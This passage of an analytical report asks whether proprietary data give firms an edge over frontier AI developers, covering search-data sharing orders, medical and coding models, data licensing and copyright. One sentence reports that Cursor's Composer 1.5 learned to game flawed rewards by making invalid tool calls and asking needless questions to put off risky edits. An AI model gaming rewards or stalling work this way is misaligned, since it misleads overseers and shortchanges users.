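Their explanation is that a company needs enough data, not the most data, and that better methods can lower the amount it needs. A small, carefully selected data set can be more useful than a large one, and synthetic data can sometimes replace real records. They also cite the older cases of Google, which overtook Yahoo with fewer users and less data, and Uber, which began with no customer records while taxi companies had plenty.

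Manne and Auer acknowledged that the market was still changing, and by late 2026 Google's Gemini models were competing with Anthropic's and OpenAI's for the top places in independent rankings. The claim that data-rich companies had lost the race was therefore premature. But Google's recovery is poor evidence for the data view, because Google also had its own chips, a large research staff and enough money to keep trying. Part of Manne and Auer's argument has held up, since Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same level without a search engine or a social network to supply them with years of user data.

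OpenAI's entry in 2022 is evidence that a company can start without a large stock of user data. We can't infer from its later success that such data are unimportant, because it has since had hundreds of millions of users and now has a lot of data itself.

The argument also gives reason to doubt the value of large, general collections of consumer data, but not of specialised records. Manne and Auer repeat the observation that someone starting a travel business would learn more from a travel site's records than from Google's or Facebook's general profiles of people. This is a reason to think that specialised records matter, as the data view claims about hospitals and law firms.

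### Ordering Google to share its search data

Governments in Europe and the United States have acted on the belief that search data keep rivals out. Article 6(11) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other search engines anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports the policy on the grounds that it should reduce barriers from scale and network effects.

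Google has offered a data set since March 2024, but PPC Land describes uptake as negligible. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google's initial proposal removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots that offer search. If Klein and colleagues are right, the proposal left out most of what a small rival needed.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on what data Google must share. Chatbots with search functions now qualify to receive it. The Commission wants to stop Google's advantage in search from extending to its own chatbots, a concern similar to Prüfer and Schottmüller's domino effect. An applicant must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It must also pass an independent audit before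 it receives any data and at least once a year afterwards.

Recipients may use the data to interpret queries, rank pages, decide which pages to index, and improve the searches that a chatbot runs before it answers. They are not allowed to use it to train general-purpose AI models. Even if the policy works, it will help chatbots find information without letting rival models train on Google's search records.

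Google may charge roughly its cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return on capital. Each recipient can get data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days. The Commission expects these limits to encourage recipients to build their own search technology. Lei and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is sensible to worry they otherwise might not, although the Chinese company in that experiment received ready-made suggestions, whereas Google will provide records that its rivals still have to learn from.

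The privacy rules remove some of the most valuable material. Google has to suppress unusually long queries and queries with rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. According to PPC Land, a word counts as rare if fewer than 50 people have used it. The remaining records can only describe users in groups of at least 1,000 who share a location, device type and language. But some rare queries, such as "can I freeze rice with peas and lemon", contain only common words, so rivals could still gain something on the queries where Cliqz was weakest.

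Google is due to start sharing data in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It challenged the EU's data-sharing order in court in late September 2026. It argues that the order lacks adequate safeguards and that users haven't knowingly consented (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), and it has asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime (*Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026, in The News International).

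A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 it ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. To qualify, a company must pass security checks and show that it plans to offer a general search engine or a product that competes with one. A chatbot company could qualify, but the European decision is more explicit on this point.

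The American order is still in dispute. Google told the court in autumn 2026 that the enforcers' demands went beyond what the order intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have also appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. The enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that changing which search engine people encounter first would help an established rival such as Bing more than access to Google's data would. A small search engine or a new chatbot has more to gain from the data, provided that people try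 the product.

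## Do models built on proprietary data outperform general frontier models?

General frontier models have overtaken most specialised models at answering exam questions and analysing published text. Models trained on hospital records still seem better at predicting what will happen to patients, although researchers have seldom tested them against the best frontier models. In coding, one company has retrained an open-weight model to perform nearly as well as the leading models at a fraction of their price.

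An organisation can use domain data in three ways. For example, a hospital that drafts discharge letters can train a model on letters that senior doctors have corrected. It can let a model look up the patient's records while writing. It can also test several models on old cases and choose the one whose drafts come closest to the corrected letters. Look-up and testing work with any model, so a hospital that relies on them will usually still want the best one. Training might instead make a cheap model good enough that the hospital no longer needs a frontier developer. The view that proprietary data will concentrate control therefore depends heavily on how well training works.

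### Early wins for general models

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, and those of small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. All scores are out of 100.

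| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Answering a series of numerical questions | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names, perhaps because GPT-4 was larger. But small models trained on labelled examples did much better than both on two of the four tasks. The model that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test, while the same kind of model scored only 17 after training on general text. On those two tasks, training on a modest set of examples of the exact task helped more than training on a large amount of financial writing.

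A general model also overtook a specialised one in medicine. Google had trained its Med-PaLM 2 model for medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) showed that GPT-4 could beat it without medical training, using a prompting method called Medprompt. As *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains, the software finds similar questions with known answers for each exam question and adds them to the request. GPT-4 then reasons step by step and answers several times with the choices in a different order, and the software combines the answers. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, GPT-4 made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialised model and became the first model to score above 90 percent. Microsoft, which sold access to GPT-4, developed the method.

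Later tests of question answering have mostly produced similar results. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. But the models differed in size and generation, so the result can't show that medical training is useless.

Models' success on exams has carried over poorly to hospital paperwork. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) had already found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters could beat much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples.

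### Predicting what will happen to patients

Epic sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, and only systems that contribute records can use it. Epic therefore runs the kind of pool that would be needed for scarce data to concentrate control over advanced AI.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on the histories of 118 million of these patients. Each history is a sequence of tokens that stand for diagnoses, drugs, test results and the passage of time. Comet learns to predict the next event, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It estimates a patient's risk by generating many possible futures. If 15 of 60 futures include a return to hospital within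 30 days, the estimated risk is 25 percent.

Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained for one task each. In predicting readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best single-task model. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who was readmitted than to a random patient who wasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Comet did worse than the single-task models at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol.

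Accuracy generally rose with scale, and on most tasks it showed no sign of levelling off. Waxler and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.520 and the best number of training tokens grows in proportion to C^0.512, where C is the amount of compute. A developer with 100 times as much compute should therefore use about 11 times as many parameters and tokens, and a single hospital would soon run out of records to supply them.

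However, better methods can reduce the amount of data a model needs. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham et al., November 2026) presents a model with four times as many parameters as its predecessor, trained on 56 percent fewer tokens. Its errors in predicting laboratory values were 18 to 46 percent smaller. The improvement can't be attributed to scale alone, because the new model also receives more kinds of data and records laboratory values in 30 steps instead of ten.

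Employees of Epic, the seller, led the work behind both results. The single-task models in the Comet study were also trained on Cosmos records, so the study shows that one large model can replace many small ones if a company has enough records. It didn't include a frontier language model, and how well one would do with the same histories is still unknown.

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has published a more direct comparison. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens from the group's records and 627 billion from the internet. The five test tasks included predicting readmission, death and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without further training, both general and specialised models did badly on every task except predicting death. After fine-tuning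 on the tasks, a Lang1 model with a billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, improving the AUROC by 3.6 to 6.8 percent. It also worked on data from another health system. Because the general models had been fine-tuned too, the gain suggests that the earlier training on hospital notes helped. The result doesn't show how the very largest models would have performed after fine-tuning.

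*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a model trained directly on medical codes. The model predicted chronic diseases better than Qwen2.5, a general model that the researchers fine-tuned on the patients' histories written as text.

Other evidence favours general models. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) cites work by Hegselmann and colleagues, who also wrote out patient records as text but used general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to turn each record into a numerical summary. Predictions from these summaries often equalled or beat those of specialised models trained on patient records. Asking a general model directly for a prediction is less effective. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) cites tests in which language models that were only prompted didn't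 reliably beat simpler models that count the events in a patient's record.

Who gains control depends mainly on how many records a hospital needs beyond its own. If a general model can summarise a patient's history well, a hospital might need only its own past cases to learn which summaries precede a readmission. Epic would then gain less power from its pool of records. If models have to learn from the records of millions of other patients first, hospitals will depend on whoever runs the pool.

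### Answering doctors' questions

OpenEvidence, a tool trained on medical literature, answers doctors' clinical questions with references. Two studies in mid-2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether it beats general models.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first study, in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on two public benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Twelve physicians rated the answers to those 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. Oermann also worked on Lang1, so he has helped produce evidence for both sides. The two results are compatible because much medical knowledge is available in published text, but the outcomes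 of NYU's patients are not.

The second study favoured the specialist system, OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. Each system's score was its wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. On questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, OpenEvidence scored lower, at +14.

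OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the study's authors are independent of the company and planned the analysis in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU study's authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool. Oermann stands by the results and says the authors made the required disclosures.

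The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU team took its real queries from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool the doctors had originally used gave the better answers. One physician told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

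Neither study isolates the value of data. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation for doctors, and they gave the general models web search but little medical prompting. More engineering doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents used over ten times as many tokens as the underlying models but were only modestly more accurate.

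### Coding assistants that learn from use

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first trained the model on more code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks in a close imitation of its own editor. A Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model went into the original Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

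Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, the company's own test. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, a public test of fixing software, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent. The report lists two scores for Kimi on that test, 65.1 and 73.0 percent, so the gain was between 0.7 and 8.6 points. The larger gain on CursorBench may mean that Cursor's test better captures what its users need, or that Cursor trained the model to suit its own test.

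A later version, Composer 2.5, cost far less than the frontier models. In mid-2026 Cursor reported that it solved 63.2 percent of CursorBench tasks at an average of $0.55 each. Anthropic's Fable 5, at its highest setting, solved 72.9 percent at $18.02 each. On 100 tasks, Fable 5 would solve about ten more and cost $1,747 more. That is roughly $180 for each extra success, which is worth paying if a programmer would need half a day to fix a failure, but not if the fix would take ten minutes.

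The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But the model scored well below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, with 69.3 percent to GPT-5.5's 82.7 percent, according to handyai's *Model Drop*.

It is harder to tell how much Cursor's usage data contributed. Cursor says it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with a model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and can produce a new version every five hours. Training an earlier model, Composer 1.5, this way led users to keep 2.28 percent more of its edits and send 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, according to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's results. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the rewards, sometimes making invalid tool calls to avoid a penalty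 or asking needless questions to put off a risky edit.

These gains are real but small. Composer 2.5 also learned from 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and Cursor hasn't disclosed what data it used for fine-tuning. The model's success is therefore good evidence that a software company can train an open-weight model to compete with frontier models, but weaker evidence that proprietary usage data explains that success. Cursor also wanted more computing power, as well as more data. Alongside Composer 2.5, it announced plans to train a larger model with SpaceXAI using ten times as much computing power.

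### The comparison that would settle a case

To separate the value of data from the quality of the model, we need to test a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the data. Suppose a law firm wants software to spot contract clauses that will lead to disputes, and has records of which past clauses did. It gets these invented scores out of 100:

| | Without the records | With the records | Value of the records |
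|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Stronger model | 78 | 88 | 10 |

The records add 20 points to the weaker model's score and 10 to the stronger one's, so the data here are less valuable with a better model but still useful. They also cut the stronger model's lead from 18 points to 8. The firm scores 80 with its records and the weaker model, slightly more than the 78 of a rival that has only the stronger model. If the next frontier model scores 82 without any records, the firm will have to upgrade its own model to stay ahead.

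The benefit of proprietary data shrinks partly because a stronger model has fewer errors left to correct. The records eliminated 20 of the weaker model's 40 errors (50 percent) and 10 of the stronger model's 22 (45 percent). The data lose little of their value when measured by the share of errors they eliminate.

Proprietary data can instead become more valuable as general models improve, if using the data takes skill. Suppose the law firm's records run to thousands of pages and contradict each other. The weaker model has trouble interpreting them, so its score rises only 5 points, from 60 to 65, while the stronger model's rises 12, from 78 to 90. The law firm then has more to gain from a frontier model, and frontier developers have more reason to seek such records.

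Cursor may have seen something similar, but its finding doesn't settle which pattern applies. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that models with better basic knowledge of code perform better after reinforcement learning. A model that starts ahead can also finish ahead without gaining more from the training than weaker models do.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) provide three of the four scores for a medical case in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*. From the notes of 702 hospital admissions, they generated 6,900 questions about what would happen later in the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. They used 6,400 of these to train an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for giving accurate probabilities, and kept 500 for testing. They work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training.

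Training on a modest set of outcomes raised the open-weight model's AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799. GPT-5 scored 0.795 without this training. The difference of 0.004 on 500 questions is too small to show which model is better, so the training roughly closed the gap between them. To know whether the data would help GPT-5 as much, we would need its score after the same training. A score below about 0.895 would mean that its AUROC rose by less than the open-weight model's.

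*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) comes close to comparing a stronger and a weaker model, each with and without the ability to look things up. On questions about reviews of medical evidence, GPT-5 answered 67.8 percent correctly and GPT-4o-mini 60.3 percent. Both improved substantially when given relevant text along with the question.

### Data that keep their value

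Proprietary data lose value fastest when a general model can learn the same things from public text. The financial text used to train BloombergGPT and the medical knowledge in Med-PaLM 2 gave only a brief advantage. A frontier developer can't get an organisation's private records from public text, though it may be able to buy or license them.

Records of outcomes are among the most durable advantages of proprietary data. They show which patients came back, which claims an insurer refused and which contracts ended in court. A model can reason about what is likely, but it needs past results to learn how often its reasoning is right in a particular setting. Before Turtel and colleagues trained their open-weight model, for example, its probabilities were hardly better, by one standard measure of error, than giving every event a 25 percent chance. Outcome records also go out of date, because patients'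 results change when a hospital changes its treatments.

Physical measurements, such as scans, blood tests and readings from machines, contain details that written descriptions leave out. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Google's small medical model MedGemma beat much larger general models on some tasks with medical images. The smallest version cost 1/500th as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. This is again a developer's test of its own product, but it suggests that specialised data can lower running costs even where a large general model is equally accurate.

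Facts too new or too private to be in the training data, such as this morning's blood test, also remain valuable. A hospital can let a model look them up, without training one, but they give the hospital no advantage over a rival that treats different patients.

Expert judgements are useful for testing models even when developers no longer need them for training. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best but differed quite a lot on the others, and GPT-5.5's rankings markedly favoured its own answers. A hospital that let a model choose its next supplier could choose badly. Its own doctors' verdicts are a better guide, and it will need them again each time a new model comes out. They are most useful if the hospital keeps them private, since a developer that trains on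 the test questions can raise its score without improving the letters.

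## Can frontier developers obtain the data that other firms hold?

Frontier developers can license data, pay experts to create it, build simulated workplaces, learn from the people who use their models, or buy the company that holds the records. These methods work well for published text and skills that many professionals share, but are much less useful for records of what happened to particular patients or clients.

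### Licences

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected publicly reported deals from 2020 to 2025. Their examples include:

| Material | Price |
|---|---|
| Music by independent artists | €0.30 to €2 per track |
| Video | $1 to $4 per minute |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per title |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines, to OpenAI | $16 million a year |
| Reddit posts, to Google | $60 million a year |
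| News Corp's journalism, to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |

A leading developer can afford all of these. At HarperCollins's price, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, about as much as one year of News Corp's journalism. The market was still growing in late 2026. Revenue at the Reuters news agency rose 12 percent in the third quarter, and trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) attributes the rise to higher licence income from AI training.

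Most licences let the data holder sell the same material to other developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat News Corp's deal as an exception, in which exclusivity raised the price. A licence therefore rarely gives one developer a lead over another, but it can end the data holder's advantage.

Suppose a law firm earns an extra $2 million a year because only it knows which contract clauses led to disputes. A developer could use those records to improve a service for 500 law firms, each of which would pay $10,000 a year more. The records are worth $5 million a year to the developer, so any price between $2 million and $5 million a year leaves both better off. Data don't wear out when copied, so the company with the most customers can often bid the most. But if the records describe only one firm's habits, other firms would pay nothing extra for the service, and the developer would have no reason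 to bid.

The seller may also be a company that pooled other people's work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that in 17 of 24 major deals, the intermediary got paid and the journalists, researchers or users who created the material got nothing. A supplier that stores many hospitals' records would be in a similar position if its contracts let it resell them.

### Experts, simulations and acquisitions

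If the holder refuses to sell its data, a developer can pay other people with the same professional training to produce similar data. Mercor, a company that connects AI laboratories with specialists, had annual revenue of about $450 million by October 2025, nine times the yearly value of the News Corp deal. It charges an hourly rate for experts' work, plus a fee for organising and checking it. Senior doctors, for example, could write and correct discharge letters for invented patients, and a developer could train a model on the letters without seeing any hospital's files.

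A developer can also build a simulated work environment, which is a copy of the software that people use at work, filled with made-up records. The developer gives the model tasks in it, such as finding a drug interaction and changing a prescription. A program or an expert checks the result, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model by reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The method works best when the result is easy to check. It can't show how often real patients return to hospital, because the designer decides how often the simulated patients return.

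Data generated by another model have a similar weakness. Radsch argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) that their quality depends on the model that produced them and on the real data used to train that model. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Buying the company that holds the data can give a developer exclusive access, which licences usually don't. Elon Musk's xAI bought the social network X, which had already supplied it with users' posts, and X restricted what other companies could use for training. Microsoft has trained AI systems on material from the professional network LinkedIn and the code-hosting site GitHub, both of which it owns. But an acquisition doesn't remove obligations to the people described in the data. Patients who consented to treatment, for example, haven't thereby agreed to let their records be used to train a chatbot.

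### Why information is hard to sell

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a difficulty in selling information. Buyers can't know what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

Buyers of data face what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer who inspects a data set can make a perfect copy and no longer needs to buy it, unlike a buyer who inspects a machine. But if the holder allows no inspection, the buyer can't tell good data from bad. Suppose half the hospitals that offer records have data worth $2 million to a developer and the other half have data worth nothing. A developer that can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $1 million. If preparing and anonymising good records costs $1.2 million, the hospitals with good records will withdraw, leaving only worthless data on sale.

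One partial solution is for the hospital to let the developer's software train on the hospital's machines, test the result on old cases and report only the improvement in the score. The developer would then know roughly what the data are worth before receiving them, if it trusts the test. But even a full inspection wouldn't establish whether the hospital has the legal right to sell the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count this legal uncertainty as a separate obstacle.

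Arrow's problem protects data holders by making their data hard to sell, but it can also hurt them when they buy AI services. To find out whether a model can draft its letters, a hospital has to show the model patients' notes and correct its mistakes. The developer may then receive valuable information without buying it, and the hospital depends on the contract to limit how the developer uses it.

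### What contracts allow and what critics allege

Nadella warned that models absorb their customers' expertise. Whether a developer may train on what customers enter depends on the kind of account. Radsch reports that large platforms have made permission to train AI systems a condition of using their products, especially the free versions. Some let users opt out, but the usual default is to include them. As Kahn noted, the leading developers say they don't train on business customers' data by default. A doctor who pastes a letter into a free personal account may therefore let the developer train on text that the hospital's contract would have protected.

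A developer that promises not to train on customers' data can still use it for other purposes. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, it said its models "don't learn from your usage". Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, accepts that this is true of the models but notes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its services and add features. OpenAI has published an analysis of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title and matched with the organisations' financial results. Anthropic analyses a million transcripts from its API for each of its reports on how people use AI.

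Chavez, who runs a company that sells privacy software, alleges that this is stealing how customers think. The facts he gives show that developers study how businesses use their products, but not that a developer trained on a business customer's material in breach of its contract.

His most striking example concerns the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a key result by August 2026, after nearly a year's work with AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough and put about 10,000 agents to work on the problem. Buckmaster posted his results on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own solution the next day. At first OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later it said a review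 had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system. If the review is right, the leak was a rumour, which no promise about training would have prevented.

A developer could also gain customers' know-how without training on their text. Suppose usage statistics show that hospitals rewrite most of a model's advice on blood thinners. The developer could hire pharmacists to write thousands of good examples and train the next model on those. Every hospital would get better letters, including those that had never corrected one. Whether this is allowed depends on what the contract says about de-identified data and statistics. Hospitals would lose their advantage in general skill, but the developer still wouldn't know which patients had returned to the hospital.

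### Closing access

Firms that hold data can try to keep developers out or charge them for access. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines from indexing its site. Cloudflare, which carries about 20 percent of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers (programs that automatically copy web pages) by default. Blocking crawlers makes it easier for publishers to charge for access, but it can't recover pages that developers have already copied.

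Publishers have less freedom to refuse Google. According to Radsch, they can't keep their work out of Google's AI features without risking their visibility in its search results. A publisher that depends on search for its readers may lose more by refusing than it could earn from a licence.

A hospital doesn't need search traffic, so it can keep its records private. It can also keep its prompts and corrections private by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it then gives up the best closed models. If it uses a closed model, it can negotiate limits on how long the developer keeps its data and on the use of de-identified data. These limits are hard to enforce because the hospital can't see what the developer trains on.

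### Copyright and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Copyright can protect material that a firm has to show to customers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which summarize the points of law in each court opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. It already had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers.

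A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross Intelligence, each with a question and four to six passages graded by relevance. The writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw headnotes (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). The best passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross thus got the Westlaw editors' judgement about which passage answers which question, as well as their words.

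The trial court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross claimed fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. A federal appeals court rejected that defence on 29 September 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling came before a full trial and decided only part of the case.

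The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, welcomed the decision. Its lawyer Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to apply to chatbots too. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

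Ross's system returned existing passages and generated no text, so the developer of a general model could argue that its purpose is different. That argument probably weakens as frontier developers sell their own legal products.

The decision leaves anyone free to use the opinions, so a developer could pay lawyers to write new questions from them. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, 25,000 questions would cost $1.25 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer but not for a small start-up. Radsch notes that larger developers also have an advantage in handling legal risk, since Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers against copyright claims over their AI products and smaller developers usually can't afford to. Strong copyright may therefore protect data holders from start-ups better than from the largest developers.

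Copyright protects a hospital's data even less. It covers the wording of a doctor's letter but not the fact that the patient returned within 30 days, so the hospital has to rely on secrecy, privacy law and contracts to protect its outcome records.

### Investors' doubts about legal publishers

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One handled legal tasks such as reviewing contracts, tracking compliance and sorting confidentiality agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters fell 16 percent. RELX, which owns the rival research service LexisNexis, fell 14 percent, and the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer fell 13 percent.

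Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* points out that the plug-in did no legal research, the part of the publishers' business that depends most on their proprietary legal data. It competed with their software for routine work, so the fall in their share prices does not show that general models had made those data worthless.

The share price falls were also large compared with the profits at stake. Legal products accounted for 45 percent of operating profit at Thomson Reuters but only 10 to 13 percent at the other two. If investors valued every dollar of profit equally, losing RELX's entire legal business would have justified a fall of at most 13 percent, but its shares fell by more than that in a day. Investors must have feared for RELX's other products too, or sold anything that looked exposed to AI.

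The fall also continued an earlier decline. *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* reports that Thomson Reuters shares were down 33 percent for the year after that day's trading. Shares worth $100 at the start of January were worth about $80 before the drop and $67 after it. By 11 November the company's Canadian shares were down about 15 percent for the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters unveils US$500 million share buyback plan* (2026). From the same $100 start, they would have been worth about $85, having recovered roughly half of the earlier loss. By then investors were worried about the company's own spending on AI.

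Legal sales at Thomson Reuters and RELX kept growing. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that revenue from legal professionals rose 9 percent in the third quarter, to $788 million. *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026) reports that RELX's legal sales rose 10 percent in the first nine months. RELX says its specialist data let it build products for which customers will pay more. Its results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they don't separate the value of the data from that of the software, brand or long contracts. Thomson Reuters has also built its own model, Thomson LLM. It sells news to developers for training while going to court to protect its headnotes, so a single holder can choose a different strategy for each kind of data.

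### The price of Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk with invented characters, and many users confided in them as friends or therapists. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, and on 2 December it announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its app, brand, AI models and user accounts (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

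The company had about 21 million accounts, but the sale excludes the accounts and data of minors, who held at least 2.1 million of them. The $32 million price works out to about $1.70 for each of the remaining 18.9 million or so accounts, and it covers the whole business as well as the conversations. On its face, this suggests that a huge private collection of chats is worth very little.

However, the price is a poor measure of the data's value. The company had faced lawsuits that blamed its chatbots for children's suicides and self-harm, and regulators were still investigating it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states tried to block the sale. The business also lost money, and a buyer that has to keep it running will pay less than the data alone might be worth. Character.AI denies that this is a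 sale to a data buyer and says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion, more than 80 times the winning bid, in a deal that brought the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes that money as a lifeline for a company that had always struggled to make a profit. Google was evidently willing to pay far more for people and technology in 2024 than anyone would pay for the platform two years later, though the lawsuits account for part of the difference. Neither price is much of a guide to the value of hospital or legal records, because role-play chats contain few verified outcomes and the largest developers already have plenty of conversations with their own users.

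### When the same firm holds both

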